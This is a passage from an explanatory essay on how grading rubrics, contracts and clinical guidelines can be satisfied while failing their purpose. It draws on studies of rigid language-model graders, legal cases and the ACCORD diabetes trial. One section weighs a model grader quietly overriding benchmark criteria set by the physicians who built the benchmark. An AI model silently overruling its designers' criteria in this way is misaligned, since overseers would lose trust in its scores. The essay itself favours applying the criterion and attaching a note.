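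Bending counts as grader error, but like the harsh grader's error in the earlier example, it can cancel part of the criteria gap.

There is some evidence that people make exceptions to rules more readily than language models do. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and 13 language models six situations in which a request broke a policy by a larger or smaller amount. In one, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but it costs $10.01. Of the people, 92.3% bought the flour. In another, a shop accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Of the people, 72.7% accepted the return.

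Most people (59.6%) approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it. The models usually refused regardless of the size of the breach, although Google's were more flexible than the rest. Even when told to reason from consequences, GPT-4o refused to spend the extra cent, because the friend might be upset.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and training could reduce their rigidity. Training OpenAI's models on 50 human explanations made their decisions more like people's, even in unrelated situations. The study supports the argument only indirectly, because the participants were applying rules such as shop policies, not grading.

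Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in about 50,000 legal decisions by three models, laypeople and legal professionals. People balanced the legal rule against justice in the particular case, whereas models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. A model told to apply a rubric may well consider only the rubric.

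Bending a rule also has risks. Schauer's main point is that people who are allowed to set a rule aside will sometimes do so wrongly. He asks whether it can be immoral to prefer a procedure that produces six mistakes per thousand decisions to one that produces ten.

Whether discretion reduces grading mistakes depends on how often the criterion is wrong. Suppose a grader with discretion corrects 70% of the criterion's errors but wrongly overrides it in 1% of the other cases. If the criterion is wrong on 10 works in 1,000, this grader makes about 13 mistakes (3 uncorrected errors and 10 new ones), while a grader who always follows the criterion makes 10. If it is wrong on 200, the totals are 68 and 200. At these rates, discretion reduces mistakes once the criterion is wrong on more than about 14 works per 1,000.

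The new errors may also favour particular people. A grader can bend criteria for people she likes while believing that she is correcting misfires. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) simulated a war crimes appeal and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Professional judges were influenced by sympathy and not by precedent, though the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes the effect of sympathy as marginal.

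Sadler lists similar problems in rubric-free marking, including bias by race or gender and the influence of what a marker knows about a student's personality. He sees little reason to think that judging criteria separately avoids them. Markers who keep to a list have less room for favouritism, but it can still affect whether they think a criterion has been met.

Waiving a rule also disadvantages people who planned their work around it. If a student cuts her best chapter to stay within the word limit and the marker then waives the limit for someone else, she has a fair complaint. Schauer thinks people often overstate the value of predictability, but it matters in any competition, including a benchmark.

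Schauer puts more weight on who has the authority to decide. Even if Congress could improve the US Constitution by rewriting it, that would not give it the right to do so. The same issue arises on a smaller scale in HealthBench. If GPT-4.1 ignored a criterion because it did not seem to serve its purpose, an OpenAI model would be overruling the physicians who helped build the benchmark, sometimes while grading another OpenAI model.

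These are good reasons not to let graders quietly change scores, but a grader can still apply the criterion as written and attach a note saying why the result looks wrong. Sadler's markers instead changed scores in private and avoided the subject with students and colleagues, so the faulty list stayed in use.

A note is enough for a benchmark, where one unfair score among thousands does little harm, but not for a student whose degree depends on the grade. According to Schauer, American judges generally follow a rule even when they think the result is slightly wrong, and set it aside only for a very strong reason. That is a reasonable compromise for decisions like the student's grade.

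### Whether what matters is just an unwritten criterion

One could object that all these examples show only that the lists were too short. The restaurant can add an exception for guide dogs, and a marker who can explain why an essay is brilliant can add that reason to the rubric. "What matters" would then just be a criterion that nobody has written down yet. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) gives this some support, since it defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely means to something else. Sadler also accepts that any explanation of a grade has to appeal to criteria.

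The objection is right about many omissions. Any physician could have said in advance that a hundredfold dosing error matters, and a criterion about the dose would have closed that part of the gap. But a marker who can explain what makes an essay brilliant after reading it may not have been able to list that reason beforehand, as the rubric's writer would have had to do.

Schauer similarly argues that if the person applying a rule may also write it at the moment of acting, in as much detail as they like, then following the rule is no different from judging the case. If a grader writes a criterion to fit an essay they have already read, the criterion is a judgement of that essay stated in general terms. It may help with the next essay, but it could not have guided the grading of this one.

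A criterion written in advance can cover everything if it is as broad as "The response serves the patient's interests", but then it only restates the purpose. Schauer compares a police officer who must ticket anyone driving over 55 miles an hour with one whose orders are to "ensure safe driving". The first only has to measure speed, while the second has to decide what is safe. A grader using the broad criterion likewise has to decide what serves the patient, which is in effect a judgement made without a rubric.

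Sadler goes further and suggests that some qualities may be impossible in principle to put into words. This is hard to establish because nobody can describe a convincing example. The reply to the objection doesn't depend on this claim, because people can fail to foresee a quality they could easily describe.

Longer lists also make grading harder. Fifty criteria form 1,225 pairs, which is too many to write a rule for each. Exceptions cause trouble even in smaller numbers. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested how well language models apply written policies to conversations. When the policies included exceptions, most models made more of their mistakes on the exceptions than on any other type of rule, often because they failed to revise a first judgement when an exception applied. Adding exceptions to a rubric can therefore narrow the criteria gap while increasing grader error.

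## Contracts: meeting the specification and serving the client

A contract also lists requirements. A supplier sometimes meets all of them and still leaves the customer worse off, or a builder violates one without harming anyone. A judge may then have to decide who pays for the bad criteria, which benchmark designers can usually avoid doing.

### A contract that passes every check

In this hypothetical example, a fish wholesaler asks an AI system to draft a contract with a company that will supply and maintain its freezers for £4,000 a month. A language model then grades the draft against a standard checklist for supply contracts.

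| Checklist item | What the draft provides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the goods and services | Four walk-in freezers, with maintenance and repairs | Met |
| States the price and payment dates | £4,000, due on the first of each month | Met |
| Sets a response time for faults | An engineer on site within eight hours | Met |
| Limits liability | The supplier pays at most one month's fees, whatever the loss | Met |
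| Allows termination | Either side may leave with 90 days' notice | Met |
| Names the governing law | England and Wales | Met |

The draft scores 100%, and all six verdicts are correct. But the wholesaler usually has £600,000 of fish in the freezers, £150,000 in the bank and no insurance for spoiled stock. If the freezers fail one night and the engineer takes the full eight hours, the wholesaler could lose all the fish, recover £4,000 and go out of business.

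The checklist has no item for comparing the cap with what the client could lose, or for checking whether insurance would cover the difference. It also doesn't record which side the client is on. A low cap protects the supplier, so the same draft would be excellent work if the supplier had asked for it.

The item is hard to repair. This draft would have failed a new item such as "The cap covers the client's largest likely loss", but a supplier that earns £48,000 a year from the contract may refuse to risk £600,000 on it. The wholesaler might do better to accept the low cap and insure the fish. To choose, a lawyer would need to know the insurance premium and what other suppliers offer, neither of which is in the draft.

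### Why contracts leave gaps

Economists call a contract complete if it settles what each side owes in every possible situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain why people can rarely write one. One of their examples is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties presumably don't intend the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

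They list several reasons for such gaps and match each with a reason designers misstate an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training. The middle column below applies their reasons to the hypothetical freezer contract.

| Reason for the gap | In the freezer contract | In an AI system's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | A flood cuts off the road to the warehouse | The designer didn't foresee a harmful side effect |
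| Covering it would cost too much | The lawyers could list forty kinds of fault but stop at five | Specifying every case would take too much engineering |
| Nobody could verify it | Whether the engineer listened carefully for a failing motor | Nobody knows how to train a system on it |
| The parties expect to revise the terms | The price, if electricity costs double | The designer plans to adjust the reward after seeing results |
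| Someone else will settle it later | What counts as a "reasonable" delay | A third party will fill in the missing part |
| One side gains by keeping quiet | The supplier knows that this model often breaks down | The designer deliberately hides some information from the system |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misstated rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, not just the result of careless engineering. They show that gaps will exist, but any particular gap may still have been avoidable. The freezer cap, for example, is an ordinary drafting mistake that any lawyer who had asked about the stock would have noticed.

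*Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), by the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, distinguishes perfunctory performance, which keeps to the letter of a contract, from consummate performance, which keeps to its spirit. In their model, a court can enforce only perfunctory performance. If people feel they got less than the contract entitled them to, they withhold consummate performance, a response Hart and Moore call shading. An engineer who could reach the warehouse in one hour but always takes eight is shading, and the wholesaler has no claim against him.

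A rubric has the same limit as Hart and Moore's court, because a grader can award points only for what someone has listed and the grader can verify. Resentment, however, probably isn't why a language model does the minimum.

### From contracts to AI objectives

People manage with incomplete contracts because the written terms are not the whole agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker on the same terms walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would feel ashamed of breaking the vase. Courts and customs add implied terms to her contract, and she can usually work out what they are.

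A designer could add a penalty for breaking things, but the right penalty would depend on the situation. The boxes might contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, so that nobody would mind a broken vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same patients, who believe that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore argue that an AI system must learn to predict what the people around it would condemn, rather than have a fixed set of norms built in.

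Today's language models have learned a lot about such norms from text, and a good one could surely explain why the freezer cap is dangerous if asked. But in the example nobody asked, and the grader's instructions cover only the six items. A junior lawyer with the same checklist would probably have raised the problem anyway, because flagging ruinous clauses is an implied term of her job and she would expect her firm to blame her if the client went bankrupt.

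Contract theory also suggests that longer checklists can do harm. If a job has several parts and an employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured parts draw effort away from the others. Schools may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, even though scores are easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to AI and suggest that designers should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

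The theory assumes that a worker has limited effort to divide, which may or may not be true of a model in training. Still, it is a reason not to assume that adding a relevant, easily graded criterion always improves a rubric.

### The wrong brand of pipe

In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, New York's highest court heard the case of a builder who had breached the specification but met its apparent purpose. Whitney reproduces the main passages in *Jacob & Youngs, Inc. v. Kent*, a page for an economics course. The builder put up a country house for more than $77,000. The specification required all the wrought-iron pipe to come from a manufacturer in Reading. Nine months after the work ended, the owner, who had moved in, learned that some of the pipe came from other factories.

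The owner's architect told the builder to replace the pipe, but most of it was already inside the walls, and replacing it would have meant demolishing large parts of a finished house. The builder refused and sued for the remaining $3,483.46 of the price.

A subcontractor had made the mistake through oversight. Reading pipe differed from the other brands only in the name stamped on it every six or seven feet, and the owner's architect had inspected the pipe on arrival without noticing. The builder offered evidence that the substitute was equally good. The trial judge excluded it and directed a verdict for the owner, but the builder won on appeal in 1921.

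Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion treated the pipe requirement as unmet. It held that when a breach is both trivial and innocent, the owner may deduct his loss but must pay the rest. To decide whether a breach qualifies, a court weighs the purpose of the requirement and the excuse for departing from it against the cruelty of enforcing it. The owner's loss was the difference in the house's value, which was little or nothing, rather than the cost of replacing the pipe.

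In rubric terms, the court left the criterion marked "not met" but reduced its weight. The court set that weight after learning how the breach had happened and what it would cost to undo, whereas a benchmark designer has to fix the weights before seeing any answers.

The owner asked for another hearing because the contract also required the builder to replace defective work. In *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921), the New York Court of Appeals refused. The court said that promise was still binding, but a defect this small entitled the owner only to damages.

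The owner therefore bore the consequences of a poorly chosen criterion. If he wanted good pipe, he had used a brand name to stand for quality, and he could not make the builder pay for the difference between the two. The ruling did not generally allow builders to install whatever they considered just as good, and a builder who deliberately broke the specification could not expect the same leniency.

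### A sewer built to plan

George Spearin followed his specification exactly, and the result failed. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918), he agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A brick sewer six feet across ran through the site and had to be moved. The Government's plans specified the new section's location, size and materials. Spearin built it as specified, and the Government accepted it.

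About a year later, heavy rain fell during a high tide. Water backed up, the new section burst in several places, and the excavation for the dock flooded. Investigators found that a dam more than five feet high in a larger sewer nearby had forced most of the water into the smaller one. The dam wasn't on the plans, and the officials in charge hadn't known about it. They had known that sewers in the area sometimes overflowed, but nobody had told Spearin.

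Repairs would have cost about $3,875. Spearin refused to continue unless the Government made the sewers safe or accepted responsibility for future damage. After fifteen months of argument, the Navy cancelled his contract and later had other builders finish the dock to different plans.

The Court ruled for Spearin because the Government had prescribed the sewer's size, materials and location, and so had implicitly guaranteed that a sewer built that way would be adequate. Spearin recovered $141,180.86, which covered his unpaid costs and the $60,000 profit he would have made.

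The Government had pointed out that the contract required Spearin to examine the site and check the plans. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a duty to check plans does not include judging whether they will achieve their purpose. The contract's checking clause concerned discrepancies in the drawings, and a careful builder could have found none even though the sewer was certain to burst in a bad enough storm. Similarly, someone who reviews a rubric for unclear wording may have no reason to ask whether the criteria as a whole are any good.

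Spearin won because the Government had dictated the method. The Court added that if the contract had left out the instructions for moving the sewer, he might have carried the risk himself. Someone who agrees to do a job for a fixed price normally has to finish it even if it is much harder than expected.

### A standard with a mistake in it

In *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a contractor that had followed a faulty specification but had also promised a result. MT Højgaard designed and installed the foundations for two offshore wind farms at Robin Rigg, in the Solway Firth between England and Scotland. The energy company E.ON required it to follow J101, an international standard for offshore wind turbines. The court explained that one value in a J101 formula was wrong by a factor of about ten. Designers who used the formula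 greatly overestimated the strength of their foundations.

The foundations began to fail soon after the project ended, and repairs cost €26.25 million. The trial judge rejected the suggestion that MT Højgaard had been negligent, according to the case summary *MT Hojgaard A/S v E.On Climate and Renewables and Others*. He still held the company liable, because E.ON's technical requirements also stated that the design must ensure a 20-year lifetime.

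The Court of Appeal disagreed. It saw a conflict between the 20-year requirement and the duty to follow J101, and thought J101 and the contract's other terms should prevail. *Fitness for Purpose*, by the barristers at Keating Chambers, quotes the court's view that the few words about 20 years were "too slender a thread" to support such a large promise.

The Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's decision. It found no real conflict, because E.ON had stated its requirements as a minimum and made the contractor responsible for identifying where the design needed to be more rigorous. MT Højgaard could have followed J101 and built something stronger. The judges added that a contractor who agrees both to use a certain design and to achieve a certain result usually takes the risk that the design can't achieve it, even if the customer chose the design.

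The judges left open whether the clause promised that the foundations would last 20 years or only that experts could objectively expect the design to last that long, but MT Højgaard had broken it on either reading.

This may seem unfair to MT Højgaard, which wasn't negligent and relied on a respected standard. The agency that published J101 had made the mistake, rather than either company, but the case was only about how MT Højgaard and E.ON had divided a risk that neither knew existed. MT Højgaard had at least agreed to design the foundations, which gave it a chance to test the formula.

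The American and British decisions come from different legal systems, but much of the difference between them comes from the contracts. Spearin promised to build a sewer to someone else's design, while MT Højgaard promised a design that would last 20 years. So whoever writes a specification tends to be responsible for its defects unless someone else has promised the result. A company that agrees only to supply an AI system that passes a hospital's own tests is like Spearin, and one that promises fewer missed diagnoses is closer to MT Højgaard.

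### What evaluations of AI legal work measure

Evaluators of AI legal work can avoid the worst problem in the freezer example by writing a separate rubric for each task. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) does this for 500 legal tasks and 600 finance tasks. Qualified lawyers wrote the legal tasks, often from questions their clients had asked, and gave each one between 10 and 30 criteria. The 9,092 legal criteria are weighted and scored in the same way as HealthBench's.

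An expert who knows the client's situation can write a criterion about a ruinous liability cap. PRBench covers this kind of advice. Its contractual risk allocation category includes the example question "Should we negotiate a higher liability cap?" In November 2025 the best model, from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, scored 0.50 on the legal tasks and 0.37 on the harder half. Newer models probably score higher.

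The benchmark's legal criteria fall into eight categories, including legal accuracy and practical utility. A model can therefore receive separate scores for getting the law right and for giving guidance that a person can act on. Models generally did better on practical utility than on most other categories.

That doesn't mean their advice was more useful than accurate. Practical utility includes next steps, strategies and checklists. A clear list of next steps under the wrong country's law could score well and still make the client lose the case. Like any rubric score, the practical utility score also depends on which useful things the rubric's author thought to list.

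One published example shows why the weights matter. A lawyer in New Hampshire, whose client filmed a police officer from his own driveway and now faces a felony charge for recording the sound, asks for the best pretrial strategy. An answer earns 10 points for citing a particular federal case, but only 3 for suggesting that the lawyer talk to the prosecutor before filing a motion. If that conversation persuaded the prosecutor to drop the charge, it might help the client more than any citation.

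The same rubric awards 8 points for arguing that the officer could not expect to go unrecorded in public, 8 for making a similar argument about the inside of the house, and 8 more for meeting a criterion that covers both places. The third criterion overlaps with the first two, although Akyürek and colleagues had told their experts to avoid redundant criteria.

In their final check, independent experts marked whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and they approved 93.9%. This check was not designed to find problems like those above, and each of the three criteria about recording could pass it. As with HealthBench's consensus criteria, approval of the listed items doesn't show what is missing, although a second expert had reviewed and edited each task earlier and may have filled some gaps.

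On 101 tasks, GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with the experts' (κ = 0.605) about as closely as two experts agreed with each other (κ = 0.589). Akyürek and colleagues chose a cheaper grader, o4-mini, because it did almost as well.

PRBench mostly tests advice, and measuring whether a drafted contract serves a client is harder. Mik (2026), in *Contractual Deepfakes*, points out that a contract can be enforceable without meeting the needs of the people who sign it. A contract can't be tested before signing the way code can be run before release. Its quality becomes clear only when the parties start to perform it or a court examines it. Until then, an evaluator has to rely on lawyers' predictions.

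Mik also argues that language models cannot reason and so cannot draft suitable contracts. She cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues in which AI tools improved lawyers' work on several litigation tasks but apparently not on contract drafting, though the tools have improved since then. Her claim that models cannot reason is hard to reconcile with their now settling open problems in mathematics, but the distinction between an enforceable contract and a suitable one doesn't depend on that claim.

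In *Artificial Incompetence*, Snell asked ChatGPT to advise different invented clients on negotiating a standard commercial lease. It recommended renegotiation less often, and asked for smaller changes, for individuals than for companies or nonprofits. A checklist for the finished lease would miss this difference, because each lease might contain every required clause even though the individuals could end up with worse terms.

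Snell regards this as discrimination, which is plausible but uncertain. A landlord may be less willing to bargain with an individual, so modest requests could sometimes be good advice. The experiment compared recommendations, not the leases real clients would have obtained.

METR's comparison of software tests with maintainers' judgements suggests a more direct method. One group of lawyers could grade drafts against a checklist, while another read the same drafts along with the client's accounts and said whether they would let the client sign. The second group would reject drafts like the freezer contract that the first group had passed.

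### The case for the letter

The judges who disagreed with Cardozo thought that courts should not correct a term, even when they can see that it fails to serve its purpose. They noted that the builder had promised to use only Reading pipe and that, as far as the evidence showed, only about two-fifths of the pipe was Reading. In their view, a specification binds the parties until they agree to change it.

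A strong reason for this view is that a judge may not know why a term is in the contract. Whitney thinks that anyone who cares about the name on a buried pipe has "a malfunctioning mind". But an owner may have had trouble with another brand, or may simply want what he paid for, and under the dissent's rule he would not have to justify that preference to a court. Cardozo's approach leaves owners a partial remedy. It applies only where the contract does not specify how much a term matters, so an owner who cares about the brand can ask for a clause that makes payment depend on it.

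Both sides also take certainty into account when they agree a price. The freezer supplier can charge £4,000 a month partly because it will never owe more than £4,000 for a breakdown. If courts raised such caps whenever a customer suffered badly, suppliers would charge everyone more, including customers who had insured their stock and didn't need the protection. This is one reason English law, as Mik explains, judges people by what they have said, written or done and not by what was in their minds.

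Inquiring into purpose is also slow. The owner of the country house discovered the pipe in March 1915, and the case ended in 1921. A literal rule would have been quicker, but it would have let the owner threaten to have the walls torn out unless the builder gave up the last payment. Whitney suggests that an owner might even insert such a clause as a trap.

*MT Højgaard* complicates the choice between letter and purpose, because a literal reading gave E.ON what it wanted. The Supreme Court gave the 20-year requirement its natural meaning. That requirement protected E.ON because it stated the result E.ON cared about, not just a method of reaching it. It was also much more specific than "serve the client's interests", since people can check whether a foundation has lasted 20 years. Where the parties can state a result that precisely, writing it into the contract gives certainty and some protection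 against faulty methods.

The argument for certainty is weaker for rubrics than for contracts. It depends largely on consent, because people who negotiate terms can reasonably expect a court to hold both sides to them. AI developers who compete on a benchmark can make a similar claim. The fish wholesaler didn't agree to anything by having its draft graded, and it probably never saw the checklist. Yet once it had signed, a court that values certainty would have good reason to enforce the cap.

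## Clinical guidelines: adherence and the patient's benefit

A doctor can see whether a patient recovers, just as E.ON could wait to see whether its foundations lasted 20 years, but the doctor can't see how the same patient would have done on a different treatment. Researchers therefore compare groups of patients in trials, and guideline writers turn the results into recommendations. Insurers and AI developers then use those recommendations as criteria.

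### From trial to recommendation to measure

A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations for treating a condition, usually a single disease. Professional societies and health agencies write them, often over several years. The guidelines aren't binding. Kaul and Khurshid explain that under American law, following a guideline can help a doctor defend against a malpractice claim, but departing from one does not in itself show malpractice.

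The *Italian guidelines on management of persons with multimorbidity and polypharmacy*, which adapt a 2016 guideline from the British health institute NICE, describe how a panel turns evidence into advice. The panel chooses a question and specifies the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes of interest. It then searches for studies, reviews the results and agrees on a recommendation.

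Turning a recommendation into a quality measure requires further decisions about which patients to count, what result passes, and which records to check. "Review the patient's medicines for harmful interactions" might become "the percentage of patients over 65 with three or more chronic conditions whose medicines a doctor reviewed in the past year". Schulze, Glassen and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Quality of Care for Older Adults With Multimorbidity*, did this for German general practice. They derived 47 candidate measures from published sources and added 4 after talking to patients and their families. An expert panel rated each measure on criteria that included whether it might create bad incentives, and kept 25.

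Few projects are this careful, and convenience often affects which measures they choose. Petrosyan, Barnsley and colleagues (2018), in *Quality indicators for ambulatory care for older adults with diabetes*, considered only measures they could calculate from Ontario's administrative records. Their experts pointed out that the resulting list covered clinical care but left out patients' preferences and relationships with their doctors.

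### One patient, five guidelines

Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, worked out what would happen if a doctor followed several guidelines at once. Their hypothetical patient is a 79-year-old woman with five moderately severe conditions: high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis (weak bones) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which makes it hard to breathe. Having several chronic conditions is common at her age. In 1999, 48% of Americans aged 65 or over on Medicare had at least three.

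Boyd and colleagues tried to keep the plan simple and cheap. They chose generic drugs with the fewest daily doses, and used one drug for two conditions where they could. The woman would still take 12 drugs. Eleven of them add up to 19 doses a day, taken at five times from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. The twelfth is a weekly tablet, after which she must sit upright for half an hour. She would also have 14 other things to do, such as exercising on most days and following a special diet.

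Without insurance, the drugs would cost her $406 a month. The most expensive, at $94, is omeprazole, which protects the stomach. She needs it because she takes naproxen, an $11 painkiller for her joints.

The recommendations also get in each other's way:

| Treatment | Condition it is for | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Naproxen | Osteoarthritis | Raises blood pressure, weakens her diuretic and, taken with aspirin, makes bleeding more likely |
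| Hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic | High blood pressure | Raises blood sugar slightly and may weaken one of her diabetes drugs |
| Calcium | Osteoporosis | May lower the level of alendronate, her other osteoporosis drug |
| Weight-bearing exercise | Osteoporosis | The diabetes guideline tells some patients with advanced nerve damage to avoid it |

Five graders, each with a checklist for one disease, could all give this plan full marks, and none would object to the number of drugs. Boyd and colleagues reviewed guidelines for nine common diseases and found that none discussed the total burden of treatment on patients or their caregivers.

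This is a thought experiment, and nobody measured whether such a patient would do worse. The interactions are possible rather than certain, and a sensible doctor would drop some of the drugs. Doctors are expected to use that kind of judgement when following the guidelines, but a doctor who does so will score lower on a measure that records only whether she prescribed each recommended drug. Boyd and colleagues worried that where insurers pay doctors partly by such measures, doctors might start to avoid patients with several diseases, because those patients would lower their scores.

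### How guidelines deal with several diseases

Two reviews published in 2011 suggest that Boyd's patient exposed a general problem. In *Current Guidelines Have Limited Applicability to Patients with Comorbid Conditions*, Lugtenberg, Burgers and colleagues (2011) reviewed 20 guidelines for COPD, depression, type 2 diabetes and osteoarthritis. Most mentioned that patients may have other diseases, and together the guidelines made 59 recommendations for such patients. Of these, 54 concerned patients with one additional disease, and the other five didn't specify. None was specifically for patients with two or more additional diseases, such as Boyd's patient, who has five diseases in total.

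Forty-six of the 59 also dealt with the easier combinations, those of related diseases such as diabetes and heart disease, whose treatments already overlap. Only eight dealt with unrelated diseases.

Fortin, Contant and colleagues (2011), in *Canadian guidelines for clinical practice*, found much the same in 16 Canadian guidelines. Fifteen made specific recommendations for patients with one additional disease, three for patients with two, and one for patients with more than two.

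Guideline writers have a reasonable defence for covering one disease at a time. Boyd's nine diseases alone form 36 pairs, 84 groups of three and 126 groups of five, and nobody could write a guideline for each. There would also be little evidence to base them on, because trials often exclude patients with several diseases. Aristotle's legislator had a similar excuse for writing laws that fitted only the usual case, but in general practice patients with only one disease are unusual. Fortin and colleagues cite a survey of 980 Canadian adults visiting their family doctors, in which nine out of ten had more than one chronic condition and about half had five or more.

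Since then, a few guidelines have covered patients with several diseases at once and advised doctors on how to set priorities, for example by reviewing which drugs a patient could stop. Such guidelines are still rare. Schulze and colleagues searched the literature from 2007 to September 2017 and found three, along with two guidance papers, that met their standards. They observed in 2022 that guidelines often still concentrate on single diseases.

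A second disease can change whether a treatment counts as good care. Petrosyan and colleagues pooled existing measures for single diseases, one of which gave credit for prescribing anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen to patients with osteoarthritis. Their experts made the same prescription a sign of poor care for older patients who also had diabetes.

### The blood-sugar target

Boyd's example shows how a set of measures could do harm. The history of one diabetes measure is better evidence, because a large trial happened to test something very close to it.

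HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. In people without diabetes, the result is normally between 4% and 6%. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), an American non-profit, uses the test in HEDIS, a set of measures for comparing health plans. At first, HEDIS counted only patients with badly controlled blood sugar, meaning results above 9%. According to the *HEDIS Information Collection Request* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, HEDIS 2007 added a stricter measure, the share of patients below 7.0%.

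NCQA took that figure from guidelines. Relias Media's *ADA/NCQA issue new diabetes measures* describes a similar change in a voluntary programme for doctors, which lowered its target from 8% to 7% to match new advice from the American Diabetes Association. The criterion was also easy to apply and left little room for grader error, because a laboratory supplied the number and someone compared it with 7.

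Two weeks after NCQA's decision, researchers happened to meet at a conference on measuring diabetes care. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, summarised the argument that followed. Supporters of a strict target expected it to move most patients towards better control. They added that doctors didn't need to get every patient below 7%, so they had no reason to overtreat difficult cases.

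Opponents predicted overtreatment anyway, especially of older people, who had less to gain from tight control and would suffer the side effects. They also objected to the sharp cut-off. A doctor who brought a patient down from 9.5% to 7.1% would get no credit under the new measure, while one who added another drug to get a patient from 7.1% to 6.9% would get full credit. Many preferred a sliding scale that gave more credit when the patient was likely to benefit more.

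The ACCORD trial, already under way, had randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to one of two targets. Half were treated intensively to bring their HbA1c below 6.0%, and the others aimed for 7.0% to 7.9%. In February 2008 the organisers stopped the intensive treatment because more of those patients were dying. By then, 257 patients had died in the intensive group (about 5%) and 203 in the other (about 4%).

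The typical patient was at 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the other group. Under the NCQA measure, the intensive group would therefore have scored much better on quality of treatment, even though more of its patients died. Rechecking the laboratory results would not have changed this.

ACCORD tested a target below 7% in people who were already at high risk and had mostly had diabetes for years, so it does not show that 7% is a bad target for everyone. In long-term follow-up of two earlier trials, treatment to around 7% soon after diagnosis was associated with less disease of the large blood vessels, according to a guideline passage reproduced by the National Quality Forum, a US organisation that reviews quality measures. The stronger criticism of the measure is that it applied one target to almost every adult with diabetes up to the age of 75.

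NCQA later narrowed the measure to stop at age 65, as the National Quality Forum's *HbA1c control for a selected population* describes. NCQA still had results for this version in 2019, when 38.4% of eligible patients in one type of commercial plan met the target. For the wider population it used a looser limit of 8%, and the insurer Anthem (2020) was asking doctors to report results against that limit. The measure changed again in 2024 and now also accepts readings from continuous glucose monitors, according to Premera's *Hemoglobin A1c Control vs. Glycemic Status Assessment* (2025).

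The guidelines still differ. A National Quality Forum worksheet records that in 2019 the American Diabetes Association recommended an HbA1c goal below 7% for many adults and a looser one for some patients with other conditions. Anthem's notice cites the American College of Physicians, which recommended between 7% and 8% for type 2 diabetes. A patient at 7.5% could meet one guideline's goal and be too high for the other's, so a criterion can follow one respectable guideline and conflict with another.

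### When following the guideline helps

These failures are a poor reason to ignore guidelines, many of which recommend treatments that clearly work. *Coping with complexity*, an article about treating people with several diseases, considers the options for a patient called Mary. In trials, treating high blood pressure like hers reduced the risk of a stroke over about four years from 5.2% to 3.3%. If a doctor followed the recommendation to treat it in 1,000 similar patients, about 19 fewer would have a stroke in that time. A trial in very old people found a similar benefit.

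Another recommendation for Mary has much weaker support. The guideline for kidney disease suggests an ACE inhibitor, a type of blood pressure drug, to stop her kidneys getting worse. The trials behind this advice involved people with diabetes or severe, progressive kidney disease, and she doesn't resemble them. The drug could also cause falls and sudden kidney damage. A grader who checked only for adherence would give equal credit for prescribing either drug.

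Doctors who don't follow a guideline rely on their own judgement, which may be worse. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies in which only about 55% to 60% of care agreed with guidelines, and they accept that outdated training or lack of knowledge probably explains some of the care that didn't. Patients would presumably gain if those doctors followed guidelines more closely. They also mention a study in which doctors seemed to follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives. Kaul and Khurshid suggest this may reflect more personal care, but doctors may also be too casual with their families.

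For patients like those in the trials, following a well-supported recommendation usually makes a good outcome more likely. But the trials tested treatments, not the practice of scoring doctors on whether they prescribe them. Mary's two drugs show why someone needs to check that a recommendation suits the patient before making it a criterion.

### What AGREE checks

Guideline writers have their own form of meta-evaluation. AGREE (Appraisal of Guidelines Research and Evaluation) is a list of 23 items that reviewers use to judge a guideline. The items fall into six domains:

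- scope and purpose
- stakeholder involvement, including whether the writers sought patients' views
- rigour of development, such as whether they searched for evidence systematically and linked it to each recommendation
- clarity and presentation
- applicability, which concerns how easily doctors can put the advice into practice
- editorial independence from funders and other interests

In the original AGREE instrument, reviewers rated each item from 1 to 4. AGREE II keeps the 23 items and six domains but uses a seven-point scale. Reviewers add up the ratings within each domain and convert the total into a percentage.

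Fortin and colleagues applied AGREE to their 16 Canadian guidelines. They also scored each guideline on 17 yes-or-no questions, adapted from Boyd's, about whether it addressed other diseases, the burden of treatment and patients' preferences. The two sets of results often conflicted.

| Guideline | Rigour of development (AGREE) | Questions answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 100% | 15 of 17 |
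| Obesity | 100% | 7 of 17 |
| Hypertension | 97% | 7 of 17 |
| Heart failure | 71% | 13 of 17 |
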